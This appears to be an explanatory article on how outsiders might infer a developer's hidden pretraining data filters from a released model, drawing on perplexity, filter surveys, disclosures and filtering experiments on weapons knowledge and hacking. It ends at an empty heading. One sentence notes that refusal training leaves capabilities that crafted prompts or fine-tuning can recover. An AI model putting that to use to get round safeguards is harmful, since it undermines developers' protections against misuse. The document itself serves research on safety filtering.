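# Inferring undisclosed pretraining data filtering from a released model's behaviour

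## What pretraining filters do and what an outsider can observe

Pretraining data filtering is the removal of text from the data a developer first trains a language model on. Developers filter out spam, garbled pages and duplicates, as well as material they consider harmful, such as pornography, personal data or technical detail about weapons. Most publish little about what they removed, but many release the model or let the public query it. This raises the question of whether someone with access only to the model can use its behaviour to infer the filtering policy, meaning the rules, classifiers and thresholds that determine what the developer removes.

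*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that counts and searches the contents of ten open corpora, so anyone can look up whether a phrase occurs in them instead of having to infer it. Most models come with no such corpus. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) points out that access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, does not bring access to its data. Knowing that a developer used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, also helps little, because it doesn't show which pages the developer selected.

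### Next-token prediction and perplexity

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The logarithm of that probability is the log-probability, which is never above zero; the closer to zero, the less surprising the token. Training adjusts the weights so that the tokens that really do come next get higher log-probabilities. To score a whole text of $n$ tokens, researchers average the negative log-probabilities and take the exponential, which gives the perplexity:

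$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\Big)$$

Suppose a model is given the opening "The lab grew" and assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the words of the continuation "a new virus", with each word counted as one token. The natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39 and −2.08, their average is −1.39, and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step. Suppose a second model, trained without most text about viruses, gives "a" and "new" the same probabilities but gives "virus" only 1/1000. Its perplexity on the same words is 20. The whole difference comes from "virus", so it can make sense to compare single words instead of whole texts.

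Real filtering recipes shift perplexity. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained small models on differently filtered versions of Common Crawl, including C4 and DCLM-Baseline. The model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 30.5 on unseen C4 text and 54.8 on DCLM-Baseline text. The model trained on DCLM-Baseline had a perplexity of 41.2 on C4 text and 32.3 on DCLM-Baseline text. Removal of text probably does not account for all of that gap, because the software that extracted DCLM's text very often puts line breaks between sentences, and a model trained on text with few such breaks will predict them badly.

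### From web page to released model

The best-documented recent pipeline belongs to Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its data and code along with the weights. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report how many web documents survived each step:

| After this step | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Crawl (104 Common Crawl snapshots, to the end of 2024) | 252.6 billion |
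| Rules on web address, length, symbols, repetition, spam and language | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of passages repeated across documents | 9.7 billion |
| Sampling by topic and quality | 3.15 billion |

About one crawled document in eighty reached the final mix, and a page could drop out for reasons unrelated to harm. It may never have entered the crawl, or it may have appeared after the cutoff date. Software then extracts the readable text from the page's code, and *FLUX* (2026) notes in its comparison of pipelines that the choice of extractor affects how much text survives. The extracted text then goes through rule-based filtering and deduplication. When Ettinger and colleagues found a cluster of near-identical pages, they kept only the most recently crawled one, so a page can be removed even though nearly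 the same text remains in the data.

The last row of the table involves a good deal of selection that the table doesn't show. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the surviving pages into 24 topics, then split each topic into 20 tiers by quality-classifier score. They trained many tiny models on different blends of topics to find the one with the best benchmark results, and this raised the share of science and software text. Within each topic, they repeated the best pages and dropped the worst. In one example, the bottom 40% is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times. A topic can therefore shrink at this step even if nobody targeted it for filtering.

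The harm filter's place in the pipeline varies, and sometimes it is not a separate step. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus built at the Chinese company Meituan, whose quality filter scores documents on safety, writing, coherence and completeness and removes any that fail on even one. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) likewise lists safety among the qualities its scoring model rates, along with factual accuracy and grammar. Some developers also redact text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions removing sensitive personal details, which leaves the rest of the page in place.

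Mid-training follows the main run and is a shorter stage on selected data. Olmo 3's mid-training covered 100 billion tokens, compared with nearly 6 trillion in the main run, and included synthetic mathematics, code and instructions with worked answers. A developer can filter the data for this stage differently from the data for the main run. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant before release.

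### Kinds of filter

For *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) read 55 technical reports and sorted their strategies for reducing harm into eight kinds, some of which select good sources instead of rejecting bad text. The strategies that matter most for inference differ in what they check.

A word blocklist flags any text that contains a listed term, regardless of context, so the list of sexual terms used to filter C4 catches sex education along with pornography. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) showed annotators sentences that such lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of them. A URL list blocks whole sites, whatever words they use. It may have little effect on a model's vocabulary if other sites discuss the same subject in the same terms.

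Heuristic rules test the form of a page, such as its length, how much it repeats itself and what fraction of its characters are letters. Their settings strongly affect how much data is kept. Li and colleagues found that a conventional set of rules kept 12.7 billion of 39.1 billion documents, while their revised set kept 34.2 billion. One conventional rule was removing mathematics because it rejected pages in which letters made up less than 80% of the characters, so they lowered the threshold to 26%. They also exempted pages on mathematics, science and code from the rules.

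A trained classifier scores each document, and the developer removes those that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold removes more of the unwanted text but also more harmless text. To save computation, developers often run a simpler filter first. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes filters meant to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, and fewer than a tenth of the documents contained two or more. The two-stage version sent only those documents to a classifier, which decided which to remove. The stricter version removed all of them without using the classifier.

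These filters remove very different amounts of text. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven of them on Common Crawl text that mentions named people. The word lists and toxicity classifiers removed between about 0.1% and 4% of sentences, depending on the filter and the group of people mentioned. A quality classifier that used Wikipedia as its model of good text removed 11% to 17%, and one that used pages linked from Reddit removed 33% to 45%. An outsider trying to detect a harm filter is therefore looking for a small effect that the much larger effect of a quality filter can obscure.

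Developers can also filter individual tokens rather than whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained a classifier to label each token as medical or not, then tried two ways of filtering the medical ones. In loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the text as context, but the model gets no training signal for predicting them. In removal, a placeholder replaces them. Either way, the model learns to predict only part of the document, so there is no longer a clear yes-or-no answer to whether the document was in the training data.

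### Three questions, in order of difficulty

A tester with one document wants to know whether it was removed. Common Crawl is public, so the tester can at least check whether the page was in it. But evidence about a single text is weak, and a positive answer does not identify the step that removed it.

*Was this category thinned out?* Answering this requires comparing the category's share of the training data with its share before filtering. Even a correct answer can mislead about why the category shrank. Li and colleagues' quality filter cut adult content, online communities and games much more heavily than average, and removed little about religion or clothing. Yet it rejected most pages for problems of form, such as garbled text or broken sentences. Someone who found a model trained on this corpus weak on gaming forums could correctly conclude that the category had shrunk, but would be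 wrong to infer a policy against it.

To identify which rule a developer used, a tester needs texts on which the candidate rules disagree, because many rules remove overlapping sets of pages. For example, the stricter filter of O'Brien and colleagues drops a harmless page with two listed terms, while the two-stage version keeps it. Among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, Stranisci and colleagues found that the list of sexual terms flagged 99.3% of those mentioning Central Americans, while the two toxicity classifiers flagged 8.1% and 0.4%. Differences this large give some hope of telling a word list from a classifier. Finding the threshold is much harder, because the tester would need many texts that score on either side of it, and the developer's classifier or a close copy to score them.

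### What each level of access permits

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes white-box, grey-box and black-box access to a model. In this report, white-box access means having the weights, grey-box access means having some token probabilities, and black-box access means having only text.

A tester who has the weights can compute the exact log-probability of any text, including text the model would never generate on its own. The tester can also inspect the model's internal activations, train it further, and repeat a test as often as the hardware allows.

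Company interfaces give limited information about token probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to several hundred models, returned log-probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. A word that a filter has made improbable will tend to be missing from that list, so the tester learns only that its probability is no higher than the lowest one shown. The values also vary between identical requests, so a tester has to average over several.

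Some interfaces also report probabilities only for the tokens a model generates, not for text that the tester supplies. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) works around this limit in closed models by asking GPT-4o a yes-or-no question and comparing the probabilities of the two answers, which is a weaker measurement. Newer systems may not report any probabilities. A user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

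With only text to work from, a tester can ask for continuations, look for memorised passages, and study which words turn up. The tester can also estimate a word's probability by sampling the same prompt repeatedly, but *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) notes the loss of efficiency. The loss is severe for rare words. Reliably distinguishing a word with probability 1/1000 from one half as likely takes tens of thousands of samples.

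### Why the base model matters

The best model to test is the base model, which has not yet been post-trained. An assistant's refusal to discuss a subject is poor evidence about its pretraining data, because the model may have been trained on a great deal of text about that subject. Rathi and Radford argue that post-training a model to refuse leaves the underlying capability in the base model, where users can often recover it with crafted prompts or a little further training.

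Post-training can also leave topic-specific marks that a tester might mistake for filtering. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports an experiment on Qwen2.5, a Chinese model whose base and assistant versions are both public. The researchers trained the base version to reproduce the assistant's internal activations on harmless text. The match carried over to other subjects but broke down on politically sensitive Chinese topics, while the same procedure on Llama 2 showed no such break. The researchers attributed the difference to Qwen's post-training. A tester with access only to the assistant could not have made this comparison.

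Many releases nevertheless lack a base model. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, one of the models they compare theirs with, has no public base model, and companies that keep their weights private typically offer only the assistant. Developers probably withhold base models partly because customers want an assistant. Safety may also be a reason, because a base model has the capabilities without the training to refuse. Even a public base model is usually a snapshot from after mid-training, so it may already have been trained on instructions and worked answers, as Olmo 3's was.

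### Presence and absence

If a model reproduces a long and distinctive passage word for word, the passage was almost certainly in its training data. Researchers have extracted such passages from several models. Recitation does not prove that a particular page got past the filter, because the words may have come from a quotation on another site or from a later training stage. It also does not show that the whole category went unfiltered, because some text always gets past a filter. Models can learn from the small amount that remains. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents.

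Failure to recite shows far less, because models cannot recite most of what they were trained on. Deduplication makes failure even less informative, because repetition is a large part of what makes a model memorise. Elazar and colleagues found that about half the documents in RedPajama, an open corpus from 2023, were duplicates. Developers now remove copies partly to prevent memorisation, which is the reason the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives.

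A model reciting a document is much stronger evidence that the document was kept than a failure to recite it is that it was removed. Suppose, for illustration, that a model can recite 1% of the documents it trained on and none that it didn't, and that a tester initially thinks a document is equally likely to have been removed or kept. If the model recites the document, the tester knows it was kept. If the model doesn't, the probability that it was removed rises only from 50% to 50.25%.

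A model's failure to recite any of a thousand documents is stronger evidence of filtering than its failure to recite one. If all of them had been in the training data, and the model independently had a 1% chance of reciting each, the chance of it reciting none would be about 1 in 23,000. This is why most attempts to detect filtering pool many texts. But the calculation depends on the 1% figure, which the tester has to estimate from comparable documents known to have been in the training data, and a model may fail on a subject for reasons other than a filter.

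## What developers have disclosed about their filters

Developers differ widely in how much they reveal about their filters. The least informative disclosure is a statement that a filter exists. A developer can also report the categories of text it removed, the method it used, the amount it removed or the measured effect on the model. The most informative disclosure is the filter's code or the data itself, ideally with versions from before and after filtering.

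These details can help an outside tester. The categories show which subjects to probe. Knowing the method lets the tester build a similar filter and use it to choose test texts. The amount removed gives a rough idea of how large a trace to expect in the model, and a measured effect gives a better one. If the developer publishes the code and data, the filtering no longer has to be inferred, but researchers can use the model to check an inference method against the known filtering. Developers do not always reveal these details in that order. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, has published a measured effect but revealed little about its method.

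### Current model reports

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, went through the documentation of ten widely used families of open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. They took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that had released a suitable model in 2025, and picked the most downloaded model from each. Six of the ten developers wrote something about curating data for safety:

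| Space given to safety-related data curation | Models |
|---|---|
| A dedicated section | Granite 3.3 (IBM) |
| A paragraph | gpt-oss (OpenAI), Nemotron-Nano (NVIDIA), Phi-4 (Microsoft) |
| One to three sentences | Qwen3 (Alibaba), Gemma 3 (Google) |
| No mention | DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5, EXAONE-Deep, LLaDA-8B |

Even this overstates how much developers reveal about pretraining, because some of the paragraph-long descriptions concern safety training at later stages. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who doesn't mention a safeguard may still have used it. A tester therefore can't use DeepSeek-R1 as an unfiltered baseline for judging other models.

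In short statements, developers often define their filter only by reference to company policy. Stranisci and Hardmeier quote the developers of Google's Gemini as writing that they "perform safety filtering to remove harmful content based on our policies". *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) calls this "blackbox" filtering and gives examples that rely on Google's and Meta's policies. A tester can learn from such a statement that a filter exists, but not whether to look for missing text about weapons, sex or politics.

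In the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google lists content its models should not produce, including child sexual abuse material, dangerous instructions, sexually explicit text and harassment. But the only material it says it filtered from the training data is "certain personal information and other sensitive data". Google may well have filtered for the other categories too, since it mentions careful pre-processing as a way to reduce these risks, but treating the list of forbidden outputs as a list of filtered topics would be a guess.

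The developers of Beam, a model from November 2026, are clearer about which categories they filter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists personal data and material "not safe for work", which usually means sexual content. The developers plan to add tailored detection for individual harms, which suggests that the current filter has no dedicated detector for something like weapons knowledge. If Beam answered questions about dangerous viruses poorly, a tester would have some reason to look for a cause other than a harm filter.

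OpenAI has named its filtering methods since GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it used classifiers and a word list to find and remove documents likely to contain inappropriate erotic content. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) covers more categories: child sexual abuse material, hateful content, violence, and information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To find such text, OpenAI used safety classifiers and its Moderation API, which rates text for harmful content. Outside developers can also use the Moderation API, so a tester could see how it scores candidate texts. The tester still couldn't reproduce the filter, because OpenAI's description gives no threshold and the other classifiers are private.

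OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company filtered these models' pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. Anyone can download the weights of gpt-oss, while those of GPT-4o are private. A trace of the filters in gpt-oss would therefore give outsiders indirect evidence about GPT-4o, though the models' training data surely differed in other ways.

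The passage on filtering gives no figure for how much text the filters removed. To test how dangerous gpt-oss could become if misused, OpenAI trained the larger model further to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It concluded that the resulting model stayed below its threshold for "High" capability in both. But this test doesn't measure the filter's effect, because it doesn't compare gpt-oss with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. The filter may have had little effect. Casper and colleagues cite a companion paper that found one implementation of filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. They find it hard to say why filtering worked better elsewhere, partly because model cards often omit how much data was filtered and how much computation was used to filter it.

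When developers publish how much data they filtered out, the figures mostly describe filtering for reasons other than harm. For example, the document counts for Olmo 3 and CuraWeb largely reflect quality rules and deduplication. Experiments such as *Deep Ignorance* do give figures for harm filters, because they were designed to study such filters.

Developers of open-data projects have disclosed the most. Stranisci and Hardmeier single out Dolma, the corpus behind the first OLMo models, as an exception to the general secrecy. Its developers published the corpus and their toxicity classifier, and checked how the classifier treated different dialects of English. C4 is even easier to test because it exists in both filtered and unfiltered versions, so anyone can compare the two to see which pages its word list removed.

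### A survey of 55 technical reports

To find reports from several generations of language models, Stranisci and Hardmeier started from leaderboards, which rank models by benchmark results. They used two older leaderboards for language understanding, two newer ones for general ability and two for safety. This gave them 47 reports, which they searched for words such as "filter", "toxic" and "hate". They then added papers that those reports cited when describing their filters. (They count 13 additions but give the total as 55, and do not explain the discrepancy.) These are the eight kinds of strategy they found:

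| Strategy | What the developer does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Uses only trusted collections, such as Wikipedia and books | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Document seeding | Picks web pages by a sign of approval, such as upvoted links on Reddit | GPT-3, MPT-7B |
| Quality-based | Removes pages that differ too much from a sample of good text | GPT-3, Gopher |
| Toxicity classifier | Removes text that a trained model scores as harmful | Qwen, Gemma, OLMo |
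| Rule-based | Removes text that matches a word list or other simple rule | T5, Falcon, Gemma |
| URL blocklist | Removes whole websites | Falcon |
| Human involvement | Asks people to choose sites or write and label examples | BLOOM, LaMDA |
| Safety policy | Applies its own internal standards | Gemini, Llama 3, EXAONE 3.5 |

The survey lists ten further models as "not mentioned", including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2 and Claude. At least the GPT-4 entry is wrong, because the *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes removing erotic text. Accounts of Meta's practice also conflict. Stranisci and Hardmeier write that the Llama 3 team detected toxic text but kept it and used the labels in a later step, whereas *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* describes a filter that applies Meta's safety standards. The Claude entry relies on a 2023 model card, and Anthropic has since published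 an experiment on filtering weapons knowledge from pretraining data. The survey is a good guide to the range of strategies, but a model's own documentation is a better source on that model.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also describe how filtering and its disclosure have changed. Developers of early models such as BERT chose reputable sources and gave little thought to harmful content. After critics drew attention to it around 2021, some developers published both their filters and the resulting data. More recent reports tend to describe filtering in general terms, without the scripts needed to repeat it. Stranisci and Hardmeier connect this with a shift of effort towards post-training. Their explanation is consistent with OpenAI's statement in the *GPT-4o System Card* that most of its effective safety measures come after pretraining, because filtering alone can't deal with harms that depend on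 context.

### What the filters removed

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, each with about 100,000 documents, and used Wikidata, a public database, to identify the people named in them. The filters differed in the kind of text they removed as well as in the amount. The list of sexual terms mostly matched words associated with pornography. The other word list, HateBase, is a collection of slurs, but its five most frequent matches included "married to" and "of white", so it also removed sentences about who was married to whom. HateBase flagged less than 1% of sentences, so any gap this left in a model would be small, and few testers would think to look for it.

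Toxicity classifiers also disagree with each other. Perspective, a service that scores text for toxicity, flagged 459 sentences. Profanity-check, a free classifier, flagged 2,155, including about 90% of Perspective's 459. The Dolma classifier flagged 2,649, but profanity-check agreed on only 35.8% of them. So when a developer reports only that it used "a toxicity classifier", it remains largely unclear which text it removed.

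Quality filters were no substitute for harm filters, because both increased the proportion of sentences that the harm filters had flagged. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of the flagged ones. The Reddit-based filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones, raising the flagged proportion by about a quarter. A model that readily produces abusive language may therefore have been trained on heavily filtered data.

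The word lists and classifiers also removed more mentions of women than of men. The list of sexual terms removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Part of the reason is that pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed. The quality filters, however, removed more mentions of men than of women.

In June 2026, Stranisci and colleagues extended this work to guardrails, which are separate models that check users' messages to a deployed assistant and its replies. They tested four pretraining filters: the two word lists, the Dolma classifier, and HateBERT, which was trained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. The three guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, an academic safety classifier. From about 103,000 Common Crawl documents, the researchers collected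 72,659 sentences flagged by at least one filter and, for comparison, 257,210 flagged by none.

Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the list of sexual terms flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. All three guardrails also flagged transgender mentions more often. HateBase flagged 3.5% of transgender mentions and 5.7% of cisgender mentions, because it does not include vocabulary specific to transgender people. These percentages exclude sentences that no filter flagged, so they don't measure how much of all web text about transgender people the sexual-terms list would remove.

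Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept most of those the filters had flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails had flagged. These figures probably exaggerate how often the systems err on ordinary text, because Stranisci and colleagues chose extra sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed.

Filters and guardrails can affect the same subjects, so comparing them matters for inference. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two systems agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The sexual-terms list scored about 0.50 with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, while the other three filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail. Nearly all the sentences about Central America in the flagged set matched the sexual-terms list, and Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of them, compared with 26.2% for other regions.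 If a chat service avoids a subject like this, a tester can't tell whether a word list removed it from the training data or a guardrail is blocking it now. Testing the model's weights directly, without the guardrail, avoids this problem.

The guardrails also detected material that none of the filters was built to catch. Each guardrail labelled between 3,921 and 10,800 of the unflagged sentences unsafe. About two thirds of Llama Guard's labels on these sentences were for intellectual property or privacy, and another 6.7% were for weapons. Outsiders therefore learn almost nothing about a model's exposure to weapons knowledge if its developer says only that it removed toxic text.

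### The Kimi K3.1 Pro comparison

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. In its launch post on the Kimi website, the company describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, with far more computing power used for post-training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises the post's section on hacking. Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. It traced the improvement to security material in its general mid-training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding material.

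Moonshot's reason for curbing its new Kimi model's hacking ability was that anyone would be able to download the weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

To measure the effect, Moonshot used an in-house test built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and it has to find a way to run code of its choice on the target. According to Maier, a task counted as solved if the model managed it within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives Moonshot's scores for Kimi K3 and a rival Chinese model:

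| Model | Tasks solved | Available outside Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% | No |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | Yes |

Moonshot can see the effect of the cuts internally, because the share of tasks the model failed doubled from 9.5% to 19.0%. Outsiders can only compare the public models. The score rises by 47.7 percentage points from K3 to K3.1 Pro, which does not suggest that Moonshot removed anything. Without the cuts, the rise would have been 57.2 points, so the removal reduced the gain by about a sixth. DeepSeek's model scores less than five points higher than K3.1 Pro, and two developers' models could easily differ by that much for other reasons.

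An outsider might even suspect that K3 was filtered, although the cuts Moonshot describes were to K3.1 Pro. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% on a British and American test, while leading US models averaged 76.2%. This test was different from Moonshot's, but the result also makes K3 look like a model trained without much security material.

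The 9.5-point difference is also less certain than it looks. Moonshot has not published the test, so nobody else can repeat the comparison. The four scores in the table match 7, 18, 19 and 17 tasks out of 21. The test could have some multiple of 21 tasks, but if it has only 21, the difference is two tasks, which could easily be chance.

The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of a pretraining filter. K3.1 Pro builds on K3, and the cuts did not affect K3's original pretraining, so the model could still use whatever it had learned about security there. AsiaOne refers to the removal of data from "the training corpus", which a reader could easily take to include pretraining. Moonshot also removed text and practice tasks at the same time, so its scores don't show how much each removal contributed to the drop. Hacking may be especially hard to filter out. Casper and colleagues regard it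 as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones, such as defending software against attack.

Maier suggests asking other developers to publish the same kind of comparison. For cuts made late in training, a developer can start both versions from the same pretrained model and pay to run only the later stages twice. For a pretraining filter, it would have to train the whole model twice. That cost is probably one reason most comparisons of pretraining filters involve much smaller models, which researchers trained specifically to study a filter.

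## Experiments in which the filter is known

Researchers can measure the trace a filter leaves by training pairs of models that differ only in whether the filter was applied to their data. Anyone who suspects an undisclosed filter needs to know how large such traces are and where they show up, but few public experiments measure this. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, explains why in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Training models from scratch costs too much for most universities and non-profits, and the companies that could afford it say little about pretraining because of competition and copyright. The pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance* alone took a computing contract worth $476,000.

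### How much each filter removed

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion were web text, and the other 50 billion were a mid-training mix of web text, scientific papers, Wikipedia and instructions. The filtered models trained on a little of their data more than once to reach the same total.

To build the blocklist, the researchers used Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model, to pick out scientific terms from 15,231 papers on subjects close to biological weapons. They dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178. The list includes "filoviruses", the family that contains Ebola, but also "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". In a test that included web pages, the blocklist flagged 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but these made up only 44% of everything it flagged. The classifier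 was meant to keep some of the other 56% from being filtered out.

The strong filter used the blocklist alone and removed 8.42% of documents from the main run and 9.36% from mid-training. Adding the classifier lowered the mid-training figure to 4.96%. The classifier still removed any flagged document that scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it kept only flagged text that it rated as almost certainly harmless. The weakest version raised that threshold to 0.5 and removed 0.94% of documents from the main run and 2.02% from mid-training. A developer could truthfully describe either the strong or the weakest version as filtering for biological weapons knowledge, although the strong one removed about 34.5 million of the main run's roughly 410 million documents and the weakest about 3.9 million.

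### What the filters did to test scores

The main test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions on weapons-related biology that is not itself considered dangerous. It measured knowledge poorly, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three larger models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw only the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly from the options alone, leaving 868.

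They also made a completion version with 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options side by side. They compute the average log-probability per token that the model gives to each answer as a continuation of the question, and count the answer with the highest average as the model's choice. Guessing gives 25% on both versions.

| Filter in main run | Filter in mid-training | Multiple choice | Completion | General knowledge |
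|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

The general-knowledge column averages four standard tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. Every filtered model did about as well as guessing on the completion questions but still did somewhat better than guessing on the multiple-choice questions, perhaps because the models had learned general tricks for choosing between options.

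The scores distinguish the filtered models from the unfiltered one, but not from each other. The four filtered models score within 3 points of one another on the multiple-choice test, and with 868 questions each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A tester with all five models could tell that four of them differed from the fifth, but not which combination of filters each had. The weakest filter might have been harder to detect. O'Brien and colleagues released the model trained with it but did not include that model in their main tests.

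The gap was probably larger than it would be in an ordinary model, because the researchers put extra science into the mid-training mix to raise the unfiltered model's WMDP-Bio score and trained until it passed 50% on the original test. Filtering would have lowered the score less if the unfiltered model had learned less of this biology.

Knowledge of ordinary biology was less affected. O'Brien and colleagues tested high-school and college biology separately and describe the effects on general abilities as minor. They claim no net loss outside biology, so there may have been some within it. The damage was small partly because, when they used the classifier in mid-training, they replaced the removed documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, so the model got about as much science as before. A tester who checked only for weakness in biology could miss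 a filter like this.

### Why a score means little without the twin

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic. Their target was information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared several ways to find it:

| Method | How it flags a document |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model learns from labelled harmful and harmless text |
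| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet applies written rules (two versions) |
| Holdout loss | A model specialised in weapons text predicts the document much better than an ordinary model does (two versions) |
| FastText | A very cheap classifier scores words and pairs of words |
| Name matching | A program measures how densely the document uses names from a list |

Chen and colleagues mention six methods, but their list has only these five headings. The prompted classifier did best on artificial test documents, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that get flagged, and a perfect score is 1. The fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94 and needed far less compute, so they used it to scan the whole corpus.

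Chen and colleagues also applied the two classifiers in sequence. The model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on weapons questions than the model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents on which the prompted classifier had excelled. An outsider testing the filtered model would have found no sign of a filter.

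The fine-tuned classifier alone worked better. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, drawing the filtered set from a larger pool to make up for what they removed. With the threshold at 0.939, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25% that guessing would give:

$$\frac{30.8-25}{33.7-25}=\frac{5.8}{8.7}\approx 0.67$$

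The filtered model lost about 33% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, a fall of 2.9 percentage points in accuracy. Each score has a margin of ±0.4 points. If that is a standard error, the fall is very unlikely to be chance, but the true loss could easily be 25% or 40% of the advantage. Chen and colleagues also tried several thresholds and highlighted this one, so the figure may slightly overstate the filter's effect.

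The same formula gives very different results for a single model in *Deep Ignorance*, depending on the test. The strong filter removed about 42% of the model's advantage over guessing on the multiple-choice questions and all of it on the completion questions. A percentage like Anthropic's therefore depends on the test as well as the filter and the model. If some of the 8.7 points for Anthropic's models also came from shortcuts, the filter removed more than 33% of their real knowledge.

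An outsider could not infer filtering from the 30.8% score without the unfiltered twin for comparison. A smaller unfiltered model could score the same, as could one whose developer had included less science in the training data. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored 39.9% and 41.2% on the full WMDP-Bio test, while Anthropic's unfiltered model scored 33.7%, although the two teams may not have used the same questions. A tester who assumed that the lowest-scoring of these three models had been filtered would have been wrong.

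To detect Anthropic's filter without the unfiltered twin, a tester would have to estimate the twin's score to well within 2.9 points. Small differences in training can move scores by nearly that much. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered and an unfiltered model extra practice with multiple-choice questions, after removing any that matched the blocklist, both gained about 2 points on WMDP-Bio. The gap between them stayed close to 10 points, which is good evidence that the filtered model lacked knowledge rather than practice, but a tester with only the filtered model could not have made this comparison.

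### What later training restores

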